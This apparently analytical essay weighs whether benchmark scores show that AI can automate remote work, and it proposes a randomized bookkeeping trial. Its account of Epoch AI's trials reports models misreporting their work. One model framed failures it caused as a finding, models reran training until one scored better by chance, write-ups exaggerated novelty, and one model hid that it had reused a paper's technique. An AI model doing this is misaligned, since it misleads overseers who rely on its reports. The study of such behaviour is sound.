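| Share of an organisation's own tasks on which AI's work needs no revision (none of 11 at Epoch AI in October 2026) | Most tasks | Few tasks, though partial scores keep rising | Automation: under 25%. Validity: over 75% |
| Remote roles that agents hold for six months without human review | Examples in several ordinary occupations by the end of 2028 | Examples only where mistakes are cheap and easy to notice | Automation: no examples by 2030. Validity: audited examples in work like bookkeeping |
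| First scores on new, hidden tests of office work (12.5 points below the public tasks on Mercor's version of GDPval) | Close to scores on older tests of the same work | Far lower at first, then rising as developers train for the test | Automation: a gap of over 30 points. Validity: a gap of under 5 points |
| Automation rate on the Remote Labor Index (41.3%) | About 90% | A plateau, because the remaining projects need skills that AI lacks | Automation: under 60%. Validity: over 90%, and similar success on kinds of project the index leaves out |
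| Growth of time horizons inside OpenAI (doubling in roughly 5 months, against 3.6 on METR's tasks) | About as fast as on benchmarks | Much slower than on benchmarks | Automation: doubling takes more than twice as long as on benchmarks. Validity: equal or faster growth |
| Judgment compared with checkable work (60% agreement with experts on research proposals, against an estimated 77% for a person) | Judgment catches up within a year or two | Little progress without training on the same kind of judgment | Automation: under 65%. Validity: over 75%, including on unfamiliar kinds of judgment |
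| Human acceptance of code that passes automatic tests (about half, for the agents of 2025) | Close to the rate for human code | Still well below it | Automation: under 60% of the human rate. Validity: over 90% |

### Strong and weak evidence

Agents doing an organisation's own work to its usual standard would be the strongest evidence, since that is what the dispute is about. Several of the other observations are informative only if they turn out a particular way. For example, if agents filled audited bookkeeping roles for six months without review, that would be very hard to explain unless they had the skills the job needs. If this didn't happen, it would show much less, because employers may be unwilling to take the risk even with a capable agent.

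For code, by contrast, a low acceptance rate would be more informative than a high one. Even sceptics such as Narayanan expect AI to do precisely specified programming, so a high rate would surprise neither side. A rate that stayed near half would be strong evidence against the automation reading, because AI developers have put more training into programming than into almost any other kind of work.

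First scores on new tests are useful only if the test makers did not choose tasks because AI fails them. Brand and Burnham note that the makers of APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, and that the effect on realism is unclear. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed about one in four tasks on a new benchmark from UC Berkeley. That figure alone doesn't favour either reading, since the agents may be weak or the tasks may have been deliberately chosen to be hard.

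A new version of an old test gives a cleaner comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare results on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, which is almost ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs on the original and 35% on the sequel, while top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but models know much less about that game, so Astra's skill can't come only from what people have written about the original. The same method would work for office tests if their makers wrote new tasks each year to the same rules.

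The comparison of judgment may be the hardest to settle. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Growth in time horizons inside companies is easier to track, as long as researchers keep delegating similar work.

Some widely reported events should tell us little about which reading is right. Both readings predict that more benchmarks will saturate, and both allow for flat employment next year. An announcement that OpenAI has built its automated AI researcher by March 2028 would also be weak evidence, unless the company published the system's success rate on randomly chosen tasks.

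### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two readings and is waiting to see whether the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index reaches 80% by the end of 2027. They give this a 70% chance if the automation reading is right and a 20% chance if the validity reading is right. These probabilities are purely illustrative. If the rate does reach 80%, Bayes' rule gives

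chance of the automation reading = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 78%

If it doesn't, the chance falls to 27%. A sceptic who started at 20% instead of 50% would move to 47% after a success.

How much an observation should change confidence in either reading depends on the ratio between its probabilities on the two readings, here 3.5 to 1. Another saturated benchmark might have a 95% chance on one reading and a 90% chance on the other, so seeing one would raise confidence in the reading that made it more likely only from 50% to 51%.

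A second success with the same 3.5-to-1 ratio would raise the probability from 78% to 92% only if it were independent of the first. Models that complete 80% of the index's projects will probably do well on another test of design work whichever reading is right, so good results on both should count for little more than a good result on one.

The calculation also changes if there is a third possibility, that AI becomes able to do most remote work within a few years but employers take much longer to hand the work over. The automation reading then requires both capable AI and fast adoption. Each column of the table starts from equal odds among the three hypotheses. The project result has a 70% chance under both the automation reading and slow adoption. The chance of audited remote roles without review by the end of 2028 is 70% with fast adoption and 20% under each of the other two hypotheses.

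| Hypothesis | At the start | Projects reach 80% | Audited roles appear | No audited roles appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation reading, with fast adoption | 33% | 44% | 64% | 16% |
| Slow adoption | 33% | 44% | 18% | 42% |
| Validity reading | 33% | 12.5% | 18% | 42% |

When slow adoption is included as a third possibility, the project result gives the automation reading a probability of 44% instead of 78%. The result is good evidence that AI can do the work, but it doesn't show how quickly employers will use it. If no audited roles appear, fast adoption becomes unlikely, while slow adoption and the validity reading remain equally likely. Telling all three apart therefore requires separate evidence about AI's abilities and about the work employers let it do.

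### A trial on a real job's tasks

The most informative test of ability would use tasks from an actual job, without letting anyone choose the ones that suit AI or the ones that defeat it. A bookkeeping firm could run it like this:

1. The firm records every request that reaches its bookkeepers over three months, including emails and small favours, and draws tasks at random. Nobody may drop a task because it is vague, dull or already easy for AI.
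2. Before the work starts, supporters of each reading publish the acceptance rate they expect. Someone also calculates a prediction from benchmark scores alone.
3. An AI agent and a human contractor each do every task. They get the same files and may ask the client the same questions.
4. The client receives both results in random order, with nothing to show who produced which, and decides whether to accept each one, send it back or reject it.
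5. The firm adds up the full cost of each, including the time people spend writing instructions, answering questions, checking and repairing. It also counts the cost of mistakes that come to light in the next six months.

The contractors are necessary because clients reject some human work too, as the maintainers did in METR's study of code.

The number of tasks depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% margin of error d and an acceptance rate p, the trial needs

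n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The margin is widest when p is 50%. If d is five points, n is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 tasks. A margin of ten points requires only 97. If the agent and the contractor did separate sets of 385 tasks, the margin on the difference between their scores could be as large as seven points. Giving both the same tasks usually narrows this margin, because a confusing request is hard for both.

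The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If half of them came from one client with chaotic records, 385 tasks would give much less information than the formula implies, so the trial would be better spread over several firms. Even then, the result would apply only to bookkeeping.

The trial should also include a few older models, because the two readings differ on what benchmark scores mean, and the newest model's acceptance rate alone wouldn't settle that. If clients accept more work from models with higher scores, and the relationship is close enough to predict the next model's acceptance rate, the benchmarks measure something important about the job. If the newest model does well but scores don't reliably predict which models succeed, automation may be close even though the validity reading is right.

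Testing separate tasks still leaves out work that nobody requests, such as noticing that a client has forgotten to mention a loan. To test this work, the firm could randomly assign whole client accounts to agents or contractors for six months and have an auditor examine the books at the end. Its own staff could keep a second set of books to protect clients, though this would cost much more.

### Trials and proposals from 2025 and 2026

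Epoch AI has run the closest thing to such a trial. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and interactive data tools. Mantell and Stewart explain that the models each had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

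*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected every result, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager who didn't check the set-up would have drawn a false conclusion, so a score of 65% can greatly overstate how useful the work is.

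The trial is good evidence that AI couldn't yet do these tasks alone, and a later round with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same outcome. But the sample is very small. Even if Epoch AI had drawn the 11 tasks at random, failing all of them would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 24%. It also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that work. Dropping solved tasks makes sense in a benchmark meant to track progress, but it would lead to underestimates of how much of a job AI can do.

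A second Epoch AI test covers a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. The human baseline was a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after the researchers adjusted for its method's slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

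Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye had to check every result, and a trial should count that kind of effort. The test is strong evidence about those two models at that one task, but a single invention can't show how often AI would succeed at research in general.

Much larger trials are possible when the work is repetitive. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 70,000 applicants for real jobs were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive.

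Unlike most AI tests, Henkel's experiment has random assignment, a human baseline and results that matter to the employer months later. It shows that AI can match or beat people at a task that requires talking to strangers, which sceptics often expect to be difficult for AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI can replace recruiters, because people still judged the interviews and made the decisions.

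Brand and Burnham called in February for benchmarks made of more complete tasks in the messy context of real work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. A list of research tasks like the one O\*NET provides for other occupations would show which parts of the job a trial had not sampled.

### Confidentiality, cost and tasks that go out of date

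A real job's task queue is full of private information. Removing it can make the tasks simpler, but leaving it in means outsiders can't inspect them. METR faced a similar problem at Anthropic, which could redact anything that wasn't already public. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

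An auditor could do something similar for a bookkeeping firm by keeping the tasks private but publishing the acceptance rates, the costs and the number of tasks the firm withheld. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but the tasks would stay out of training data. For AI research, Naam wants companies to compete to publish the most informative records and criticises Anthropic for releasing less than OpenAI.

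The cost depends mainly on how long the tasks are. If a contractor needs three hours per task and a client needs an hour to judge both results, 385 tasks take 1,540 hours of human work. At $60 an hour, that is about $92,000 before the cost of running the agent. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make. The trial would be expensive by that standard, but a large company or foundation could easily afford it. If each task took 32 hours, the contractors alone would need 12,320 hours, so a trial of week-long tasks would probably need a smaller sample, which would widen the margin of error.

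Tasks also go out of date. By the time Owen and Bye finished writing up their test, newer models were out, and their training data probably included the paper with the human solution. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's technique, which it did not mention in its write-up. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyze what to expect from the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

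Drawing tasks from a live queue avoids most of this problem, because no model can have seen a request that a client has just sent. The firm could repeat the trial every six months with 97 new tasks, enough to detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 40% to 60%. It would need to pay contractors again each time, because a new batch of tasks might be easier or harder than the last.
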